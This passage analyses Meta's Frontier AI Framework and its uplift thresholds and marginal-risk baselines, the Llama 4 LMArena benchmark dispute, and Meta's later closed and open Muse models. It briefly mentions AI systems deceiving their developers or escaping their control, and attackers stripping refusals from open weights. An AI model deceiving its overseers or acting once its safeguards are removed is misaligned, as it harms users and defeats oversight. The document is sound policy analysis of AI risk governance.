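Under the framework, whether Meta releases a model depends on whether the model provides "significant uplift", but Meta did not say how much uplift is significant. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough "to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts would discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. Meta acknowledged that it had no fixed pass marks for the enabling capabilities either.

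It is hard to measure how much a model helps people complete a task. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model and 15% succeed with one. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few companies could recruit so many people to attempt difficult laboratory work. Most of Meta's peers were no more precise. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and found phrases like "meaningful uplift" with no explanation of what would count as meaningful.

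Even so, a threshold of this kind falls short of what Meta had agreed to in Seoul. An outsider who read all of Meta's test results still could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, because it was wherever senior staff decided to put it, and those staff would also know how far Meta was behind its competitors.

### Could the rules bind a developer that is behind?

The framework may not have applied to a trailing developer's models. Meta said in the opening section that the rules covered its most advanced forthcoming models, those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. In the appendix, however, it defined frontier AI only as models that "exceed" those capabilities, which would limit the rules to a model more capable than any other. Llama 3.1 405B would not have met that definition, since it trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hardest tests. It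 might have qualified under the opening section, depending on how close a model must come to count as a match.

The inconsistency looks more like careless drafting than a deliberate loophole, and the governments in Seoul had also used "match or exceed". But even the broader wording leaves out a developer that is clearly behind. One argument for leaving it out is that a model far behind the frontier probably offers attackers little they cannot get elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise adjusts its demands to how a release compares with the closed frontier, and recommends the most intensive testing for open models that go beyond it.

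The argument is weaker when the leading models are closed. A closed model capable of serious harm might do little, because its developer filters requests and bans abusers. If a trailing developer then publishes an equally capable model, people can use it without those controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that put open-weight models six to twelve months behind the closed frontier, so the delay may be short. A model a year behind today's leaders can be more dangerous than any that existed when Meta wrote its rules.

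A model that did fall within the rules would then have to satisfy the "uniquely" condition. According to the appendix, a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and a rival each had a model that could enable a group to carry out a scenario, the group could use either, so neither would be unique. In the week the framework was published, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small team of human experts, could do the same job. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, also found it unclear how Meta put the definition into practice.

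Part of Meta's reasoning fails if a rival's model can already carry people through a catastrophic scenario. Meta argued that if its own model does not uniquely enable a scenario, then "this essential part is still a barrier" and nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. That holds if no model can carry people through the scenario. If a rival's model already can, the barrier is gone, and Meta's model does not uniquely enable the scenario because the rival's model enables it too.

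The model would not be rated high risk either, because that level covers only models that do not enable a threat scenario. It might well count as moderate risk and be ready for release. Meta measured uplift against a control group with access to "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models", so a new model that helped no more than an existing one would show no uplift.

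The "net new" criterion has a similar effect on the list of outcomes. Meta said that it might remove an outcome that no longer met its criteria. If a competitor's model could find and exploit software flaws automatically, people could bring about Cyber 2 with existing tools, and Meta would have grounds to stop testing for it. A leading developer benefits less from these rules, because its best model is often the first to reach a new capability, which leaves no comparable model to cite.

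### How the baseline moves

Comparisons with existing models can also miss a large increase in risk if it comes in small steps. Suppose 10% of people who attempt a dangerous task succeed without any AI model, and each new release adds 4 percentage points to the success rate. A developer that counts a rise of 5 points as significant would not count any of these releases as significant when comparing each with the one before, even as the total increase grows.

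| Invented figures | Success rate | Rise since the previous release | Rise since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 10% | – | – |
| First release | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second release | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third release | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth release | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth release | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

After five releases, the success rate has risen by 20 points to three times its starting level, yet no release has crossed the threshold. With a fixed baseline, the second release would have crossed it. The result is the same whether five companies make one release each or one company makes all five, unless that company excludes its own earlier models from the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists this among the points developers need to settle. Meta's phrase "existing AI models"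 does not exclude Llama.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline compares a new model with the technology available before modern AI, such as that of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use, and recommends that they do. Meta's definition of an uplift study uses a post-AI baseline. Other companies have shown that a fixed, pre-AI baseline is possible. In a passage that METR quotes, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with its model and with "2023-level online resources".

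Closed models raise another difficulty, because what a model can do differs from what the public can get it to do. Suppose the task is the same and a leading company offers a closed model.

| Invented figures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 10% |
| People using the closed model, which refuses most harmful requests | 13% |
| People using the closed model with its safeguards removed | 25% |
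| People using a new open-weight model after removing its refusals | 25% |

Meta did not say whether it would compare the open release with what people can actually get from the closed model or with the closed model's full ability. The open release adds 12 points under the first comparison, which is well over the threshold, and nothing under the second.

OpenAI faced the same choice when it prepared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse harmful requests. This version represented the most an attacker could get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards. The comparison with open-weight models is sounder, since anyone can download and alter them. The comparison with o3 favours a new release because it assumes that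 o3's safeguards achieve nothing.

Open releases also affect the baseline for longer than closed ones, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. An open release that Meta judges acceptable therefore becomes part of the baseline for every later model, including other companies' models. Microsoft, for example, took account of "currently available open-weights models" in its framework, according to Williams and colleagues.

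### The case for comparing models with what exists

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to ask how much risk a release would add. A model that repeats what is in a public textbook may answer alarming questions accurately, but keeping it from the public would protect hardly anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. Holding a model back also means losing benefits of openness, such as competition and transparency.

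Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method with six steps, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it. An analyst should

1. specify the threat;
2. work out the existing risk without open models;
3. work out the existing defences;
4. present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk;
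6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Meta's framework covers the first step well and partly covers the second and fourth. It has much less on existing defences, although these can determine whether a release causes harm. For instance, a model that writes convincing messages to fraud victims does less damage if banks are good at stopping fraudulent payments.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier work on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to measure the marginal risk. They argued that many disputes about open models arose because people had studied different steps and made different assumptions. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed the marginal risk of open-weight models as unclear. This uncertainty weakens confident claims on both sides, and a developer cannot use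 the lack of measurements to show that a release adds little risk.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating their absolute probability, but researchers can compare how two groups perform on the same task. Williams and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, call the general approach sensible and point to its use in nuclear energy and transport. One European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

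The argument is strongest when an equivalent open model is already available. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, two weeks before Meta's framework appeared, and had made no promises in Seoul. If R1 could already help attackers with a task, they would still have that help if Meta withheld a similar model, and Meta would lose users to DeepSeek.

This defends the comparison but does not set a limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for governments, accepts that marginal risk helps to keep precautions in proportion. It adds that a company or regulator must first fix a tolerable level of risk, because small increases could otherwise add up to an unacceptable one. It also notes that better defences in society could keep the added risk low as models improve. In the first invented example, a developer could rule that no release may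 add more than 5 points or take the success rate above 20%. The first two releases would pass and the third would not.

The developer of the third release could reasonably complain, since its model adds no more to the success rate than the earlier ones did. Once the rate has reached 30%, holding back a sixth release prevents a rise of only 4 more points. This leaves no company responsible for the total, though each can be right about its own contribution. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could get worse if companies also allowed for models they expected from competitors, because each might then act recklessly on the assumption that the others would. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not compare a new frontier model with every available model, because models without adequate safeguards are already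 widespread.

Some harms also grow with every release, even when the models are alike. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which hurts more people as more people use poorly protected models. They add that attackers can combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. A blunter forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares marginal-risk reasoning to that of a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. This is a fair criticism of a laboratory that excuses itself because others are careless too, but not of marginal risk in general. Each laboratory adds its own chance of an accident, which a proper calculation would count, while a second copy of the same dangerous information adds much less risk.

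Meta's approach is therefore easiest to defend when a release closely resembles open models already in wide use. Its rules did not distinguish such a release from one whose only comparable models are closed, for which the approach is hardest to defend.

### Credit and criticism

Early coverage focused on Meta's admission that a model could be too dangerous to release. Tom's Guide ran the headline *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. The Center for AI Policy called the admission "a refreshing concession" after Meta's long campaign for open-source AI, but noted that Meta had already promised such thresholds in Seoul. The commitment was also firmer than many. METR counted Meta among only seven companies with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the joint highest mark for its promise to stop, but noted that the promise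 depended on the word "uniquely".

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Meta's came fourth.

| Area | Meta | Median company | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 17% | 28% |
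| Reducing risks | 20% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% |

Every company's marks are low, partly because the criteria describe an ideal. Meta did best at describing the threats it feared, with the highest mark of all for its threat scenarios, and worse at explaining how it would respond to them. Its safeguards were meant to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which Stelling and colleagues gave 10% because Meta never specified how strong the safeguards had to be. It listed some safeguards as examples but did not tie them to its thresholds. Meta also received 0% for internal audit and 10% for outside review, so staff who wanted to release a model would face little independent challenge.

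The most serious omission was loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. All six of Meta's outcomes involve people misusing a model. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind covered models that deceive their developers, while Naver and xAI explicitly covered loss of control. The Center for AI Policy thought the gap strange when experts expected agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to be a major trend of 2025. Meta considered agents as tools, since all three cyber scenarios involve a model working through a long task by itself. It also noted that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable, but did not treat such a model as a danger in itself. In 2026 Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the rules, added loss of control and replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially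 contribute".

The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model crossed a threshold only if it had *all* the enabling capabilities, so help with a single important step would not count. This slightly misreads the framework, because Meta used the full set of capabilities to decide whether a model needed further tests, and a model could reach the high level by giving significant help with key tasks. But the objection is partly right, since a model that lacked one capability might never get the uplift study that would show how much it helped with the rest.

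The group complained more broadly that no American law obliged Meta to keep its promises, which was true in February 2025. California has since passed SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague terms such as "significant uplift" would make a violation hard to prove.

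All these marks are for what Meta wrote. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but they report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, and warn that a company that makes detailed promises may not keep them.

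## What did the Llama 4 release show about Meta's testing?

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, two months after it published its safety framework. Its announcement quoted a high rating from LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, but Meta had earned that rating with a version of the model that it did not release. Users noticed the difference within days, and the version they could download ranked far lower. This is good evidence that Meta presented its model's abilities misleadingly, but much weaker evidence about its safety testing, on which it published very little.

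### Scout, Maverick and an experimental version

The two models, Scout and Maverick, were Meta's first to use a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary model uses all its weights on every token, which is a word or part of a word. At many points in its calculations, Maverick instead sends each token through one shared block of weights and one of 128 specialised "expert" blocks. It therefore uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Scout also uses 17 billion at a time, out of 109 billion. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that Meta was still training.

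Meta wrote that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding. Meta also advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, though it had trained the model on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to make longer ones work.

By Meta's own figures, the released Maverick was a real improvement on Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported the scores in the model card *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct*, a technical summary that accompanies the weights. Maverick scored 69.8% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.0% for the older model, and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, compared with 27.7%.

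The dispute was about a different number, Maverick's rating of 1417 on LMArena. Meta cited it to support a claim of "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". A careful reader could see that this was not quite the model on offer, but Meta's claim still combined the low cost of the model people could download with the rating of one they could not. Meta added in fine print that the version it tested was "optimized for conversationality", according to a report quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

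### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

Visitors to LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, type in a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site became popular because it tests models on whatever people choose to ask, which multiple-choice exams cannot do. However, the votes also reflect voters' tastes. A month before Llama 4 came out, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, listed several weaknesses in the site's design, including that developers could fit their models to the formats and subjects popular there.

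LMArena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the gap between two models' ratings matters, and models with equal ratings should each win half the time. If one model wins 64 of 100 votes against another, the best estimate is that its rating is 100 points higher. With hundreds of models, LMArena chooses the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. It can then compare two models that have never been matched against each other, because both have faced some of the same opponents.

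News reports about the version people could download focused on its rank rather than its rating, so the table applies the formula to Maverick's rating of 1417 and a range of possible ratings for that version.

| Rating of the released version | Gap below 1417 | Votes the experimental version should win |
|---|---|---|
| 1367 | 50 points | 57% |
| 1317 | 100 points | 64% |
| 1267 | 150 points | 70% |
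| 1217 | 200 points | 76% |

Even with a gap of 200 points, voters would prefer the weaker version about a quarter of the time. Many models have similar ratings, so a model can fall far down the ranking and still win a fair share of its votes.

### The ranked model and the released model

The experimental Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When people tried the released version, they quickly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen on the site.

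LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles so that people could judge for themselves. It also promised to add the downloadable version of the model and to update its policies in favour of "fair, reproducible evaluations".

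The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd. Tech Edt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post of 11 April giving that rank, and lists GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it. Most of these had been available for months.

In Meta's defence, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had submitted this one under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The votes also reflected a real preference for the experimental version's answers.

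LMArena shares some of the blame. It later wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but it had listed one that nobody could download. Still, Meta could have avoided the dispute by publishing the experimental version's weights too, or by quoting the released version's rating. Meta had little reason to put the 1417 rating in its announcement except to make the released model look better.

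### Picking the best of 27 versions

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested many versions on LMArena before the launch. Developers could test several models privately under code names, and the public saw a score only for the one they chose to release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to the site. They disclosed this and said they had begun the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than its competitors' models.

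"The Leaderboard Illusion" drew on records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers collected another 5,800 battles from LMArena between January and March 2025 to find the private models, partly by asking models about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March alone. Google had ten over the three months, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

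#### Why the highest score is too high

A rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so luck can make it too high or too low. Both are equally likely when a developer submits one model, but a developer that submits many and publishes only the highest rating tends to pick one that was too high.

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's rating equals the model's true rating plus a normally distributed random error. Any given copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard deviations above the true one.

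Against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. At the time, LMArena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, which gives a standard deviation of about 8 points.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the highest rating, in standard deviations | In points, after 2,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 |
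| 5 | 1.16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18 |

Sixteen points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%. That matters when the leaders are close, but luck of this size is unlikely to explain a drop from second place to 32nd. The model probably dropped mainly because Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters.

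Singh and colleagues claimed larger effects. They simulated a developer whose versions had ratings scattered around 1200, and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions. They summarized the same simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from only ten versions. These figures are inconsistent, since the first implies a standard deviation in the ratings of about 27 points and the second implies about 65.

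To test the site itself, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two differently trained versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

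#### LMArena's objections

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. It says that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the result depended almost entirely on that choice. This objection is correct, as the mismatch between 50 and 100 points illustrates. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible.

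LMArena also argued that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had scored within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits such random differences.

A stronger objection is that the excess shrinks after release as new people vote. If the chosen copy's rating is 16 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 should reduce the excess to about 8 points. People who check the leaderboard a few months later will then see a more accurate rating, but those who read the launch announcement will still see the early one.

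LMArena added that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. When versions differ in quality, most of the advantage from choosing the top scorer remains when new votes are collected. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance in the voting adds error with a standard deviation of 8. The top scorer of 27 versions would then score about 43 points above the average, and about 37 of those points would be real. But "better" here means better at winning votes on LMArena, and users benefit only if the developer releases the version it chose.

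Nobody outside Meta and LMArena has shown how Meta chose its experimental version. Singh and colleagues' count of the private versions shows that Meta could have picked the one with the highest score, but they did not have the scores to check whether it did.

#### Learning what voters like

Private testing can also help a developer train its next version, because each battle supplies a real prompt. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of such data. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little.

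LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as its judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with LMArena's. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a developer can train for this kind of contest without making its model much better at anything else, but it does not show that Meta trained Llama 4 on the prompts it collected.

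Singh and colleagues also argued that private testing was unfair because LMArena offered it to a few large companies without announcing it. LMArena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even if the policy gave every developer equal access, a large company can afford to prepare many more versions than a university laboratory.

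Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for instance to three. LMArena chose a milder remedy. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Meta tested 27 versions, so its score would have received the label. The fresh votes would have corrected for luck, but only a rule that LMArena must test the public version can reveal that a ranked model differs from the released one.

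### Test questions in the training data

A more serious accusation spread online the weekend of the launch. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, someone claimed to have resigned from Meta because its leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of Llama 4's training. According to the post, the model was still far behind the best open models after repeated training, and the aim was a result that "looks okay" across several tests. The writer had also heard that a Meta vice-president resigned for the same reason.

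Training a model on test questions would be worse than submitting a customised version to LMArena. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems, so users learn almost nothing from its score. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice-president who had set his team the goal of matching GPT-4, said claims of training on test sets were "simply not true".

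The post included no documents, and part of it was hearsay. Critics also pointed to Meta's record. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes a study that Susan Zhang, a former Meta researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, shared in February 2025. It found that more than half the test samples from several major benchmarks were in the data used to train the first Llama. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web, where many test questions are available. The overlap inflates scores even when it is accidental, but it is not evidence that anyone at Meta deliberately added test questions to Llama 4's training data two years later.

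Meta could have answered the allegation more convincingly by measuring how much of its test material appeared in the training data. It published no such figure for Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose. One of Meta's results counts slightly against the allegation. The LiveCodeBench problems in the model card date from October 2024 to February 2025, and Meta's main training data ended in August 2024, so Maverick's improvement on those problems cannot come from seeing them in that data. The problems could still have entered during fine-tuning, which is when the post alleged the cheating happened.

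### LeCun's remarks

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to extracts in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

LeCun's statement goes further than the LMArena dispute because he referred to more than one benchmark. Suppose one version of a model scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on coding, and another scores 65% and 75%. If the developer reports 80% and 75%, both scores are real, but users can't get both from the same version.

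LeCun was a senior figure with no obvious reason to invent a fault in his own company's work, though The Decoder reports that he was leaving to found a start-up and criticised Meta's AI management in the same interview. He does not identify the benchmarks or the versions in the quoted remarks, so outsiders cannot tell which of Meta's published scores to discount. The remarks also do not support the claim about test questions, since a team can use different models for different tests without training any of them on the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta itself later acknowledged using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

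### What open release made possible

LMArena issued its statement three days after the launch, and the released version's low rank became public three days later. Open release helped expose the difference between the two versions, because anyone with suitable hardware could run Maverick and compare its answers with those on LMArena. LMArena could also add the downloadable version from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Meta could not quietly replace the weights people already had with a version that behaved more like the ranked one.

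Outsiders can also check a closed model by sending prompts through its API, and LMArena tests many closed models that way. Singh and colleagues note that LMArena does not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matches the one in the developer's public API, so a similar mismatch could happen with a closed model. But the developer can change what runs behind the API, and a tester who gets a different result a week later may not know why. Downloaded weights stay the same, so other people can repeat the test.

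Meta never published the experimental version's weights, so outsiders could study it only through the battles that LMArena released. They also could not inspect the training data, which made the allegation about test questions harder to settle than the mismatch in style.

### What Meta published about safety testing

According to the Llama 4 model card, experts in security and other fields red-teamed the models, and specialists assessed risks to children. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to judge whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase an attacker's ability. For cyberattacks, it identified the abilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and comparable models for them. It concluded that the models did not create a risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but stated no equivalent conclusion for chemical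 and biological weapons. Meta published no scores for any of these tests, and Stanford CRFM found that it had not disclosed any outside evaluators. The card's references to threat scenarios and catastrophic outcomes resemble the Frontier AI Framework, but Meta did not mention the framework in the card or the launch announcement. It may have considered Llama 4 exempt because the framework covered only models at or beyond the frontier. Meta later promised to publish evaluation results and the reasons for its release decisions.

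The LMArena evidence does not show that Meta skipped these tests or misreported their results. Tuning a chatbot to win votes is different from testing whether it can help make a weapon, and different staff may have done each. But the episode makes it harder to accept Meta's safety conclusions without seeing the data behind them. Meta had an interest in reporting that its model was both capable and safe, and in the case where outsiders could check its claim about capability, they found it misleading.

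The quick discovery of the mismatch also doesn't show how well outsiders would catch a safety problem. Anyone can notice that a chatbot has stopped using emojis, but finding out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon takes specialists and an uplift study. Meta did not publish the materials that would let others repeat its tests. People who have the weights can at least design new tests and remove the model's refusals to see what it can do, which a closed developer might not allow. But they can start only after the release, when Meta can still correct a misleading rating but cannot recall a dangerous model.

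The LMArena dispute also shows why it matters which version of a model a developer tests. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Llama together with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters prompts and answers. Those results do not describe a copy of Llama run without the filter. A useful safety test of an open-weight model would cover the weights alone and report the most dangerous result from many attempts to alter them, because an attacker can also try many times and keep the most effective version.

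## Why did Meta reorganise around superintelligence, and which models did it then keep closed?

Meta rebuilt its AI division in the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 left it behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It spent more than $14 billion on a stake in another company, put that company's founder in charge of its AI work and offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. In April 2026 Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, but kept the weights private. It has since published the weights of two Muse models, neither of which was its best at the time. Llama 4's failure explains the reorganisation well, but not why Meta closed its models or later reopened some of them.

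### From Behemoth to a new laboratory

In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because its engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier models. Meta never published Behemoth's weights.

In June Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reports that the shares were non-voting and that the deal valued Scale at $29 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new team and became Meta's chief AI officer. At the end of the month Zuckerberg announced a wider division under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

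The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* summarises a September 2026 podcast interview in which Zuckerberg explained what had gone wrong. He said he had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would resemble Meta's other work on machine learning, and he thought Llama 4 was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on". His remedy was a small team who could hold the whole project in their heads, seated around his own desk. He described a problem of skill and organisation and did not blame open release, so Meta could have reorganised in the same way and kept publishing its weights.

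According to The Decoder, Meta offered researchers at Apple and the leading AI companies up to several hundred million dollars each to join the small team, and some reports put the largest offers above a billion. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed the general range and said the deals were spread over several years. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* notes that nobody had accepted one set of offers, and that Zuckerberg seemed to have trouble finding a chief scientist before he promoted someone he had hired in June. The article suggests that researchers may have sensed a lack of ambition, since Zuckerberg reportedly told recruits that self-improving AI would get very good at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos.

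In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, Meta's older research laboratory, according to news reports. The cuts spared Wang's team. In November Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR in 2013 and was one of the best-known defenders of open AI research, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

The new team's first model was late. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had delayed a model code-named Avocado, planned for release that month, because it did worse than models from Google and other companies at reasoning, coding and writing. According to MediaPost's account of the report, Meta was also said to be considering temporarily licensing Google's Gemini to run its own products. Meta apparently launched Avocado in April as Muse Spark.

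### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg explained the new goal in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, published on Meta's website on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was now in sight. He claimed that other companies wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. He said Meta would instead give each person an assistant that understood their goals and helped achieve them, often through devices such as glasses.

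The letter's remark about being careful with open source takes up half a sentence. Zuckerberg did not say which risks would stop a release, which kinds of model Meta would keep private or who would decide. He had already told Patel in 2024 that Meta would hold back a model it could not release responsibly, but his emphasis had since changed. In 2024 he had presented open release as a main way of spreading the benefits of AI. In the letter he still wanted to share the benefits "as broadly as possible", but he described doing this by putting the technology into products that billions of people already used.

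A company can do that with closed models, and The Decoder concluded from the letter that Meta probably would not publish its most advanced AI. Zuckerberg had not said so, but the conclusion has been right so far.

### The Muse models

| Date | Model | How outsiders could use it | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's assistant; API for selected partners | Closed |
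| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Paid API | Closed |
| By 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta's products and API | Closed at launch; Meta promised the weights on 10 August |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Download | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | API and Muse Code, Meta's coding tool | Closed; Meta had not decided whether to publish |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | API and Muse Code; Full only for Muse Code subscribers | Closed |
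| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Download, or through other companies' APIs | Open, Muse Model License with commercial limits |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Paid API | Closed |

The table leaves out Meta's image and video models, as well as a personal agent, confusingly called just Muse, that Meta launched in September.

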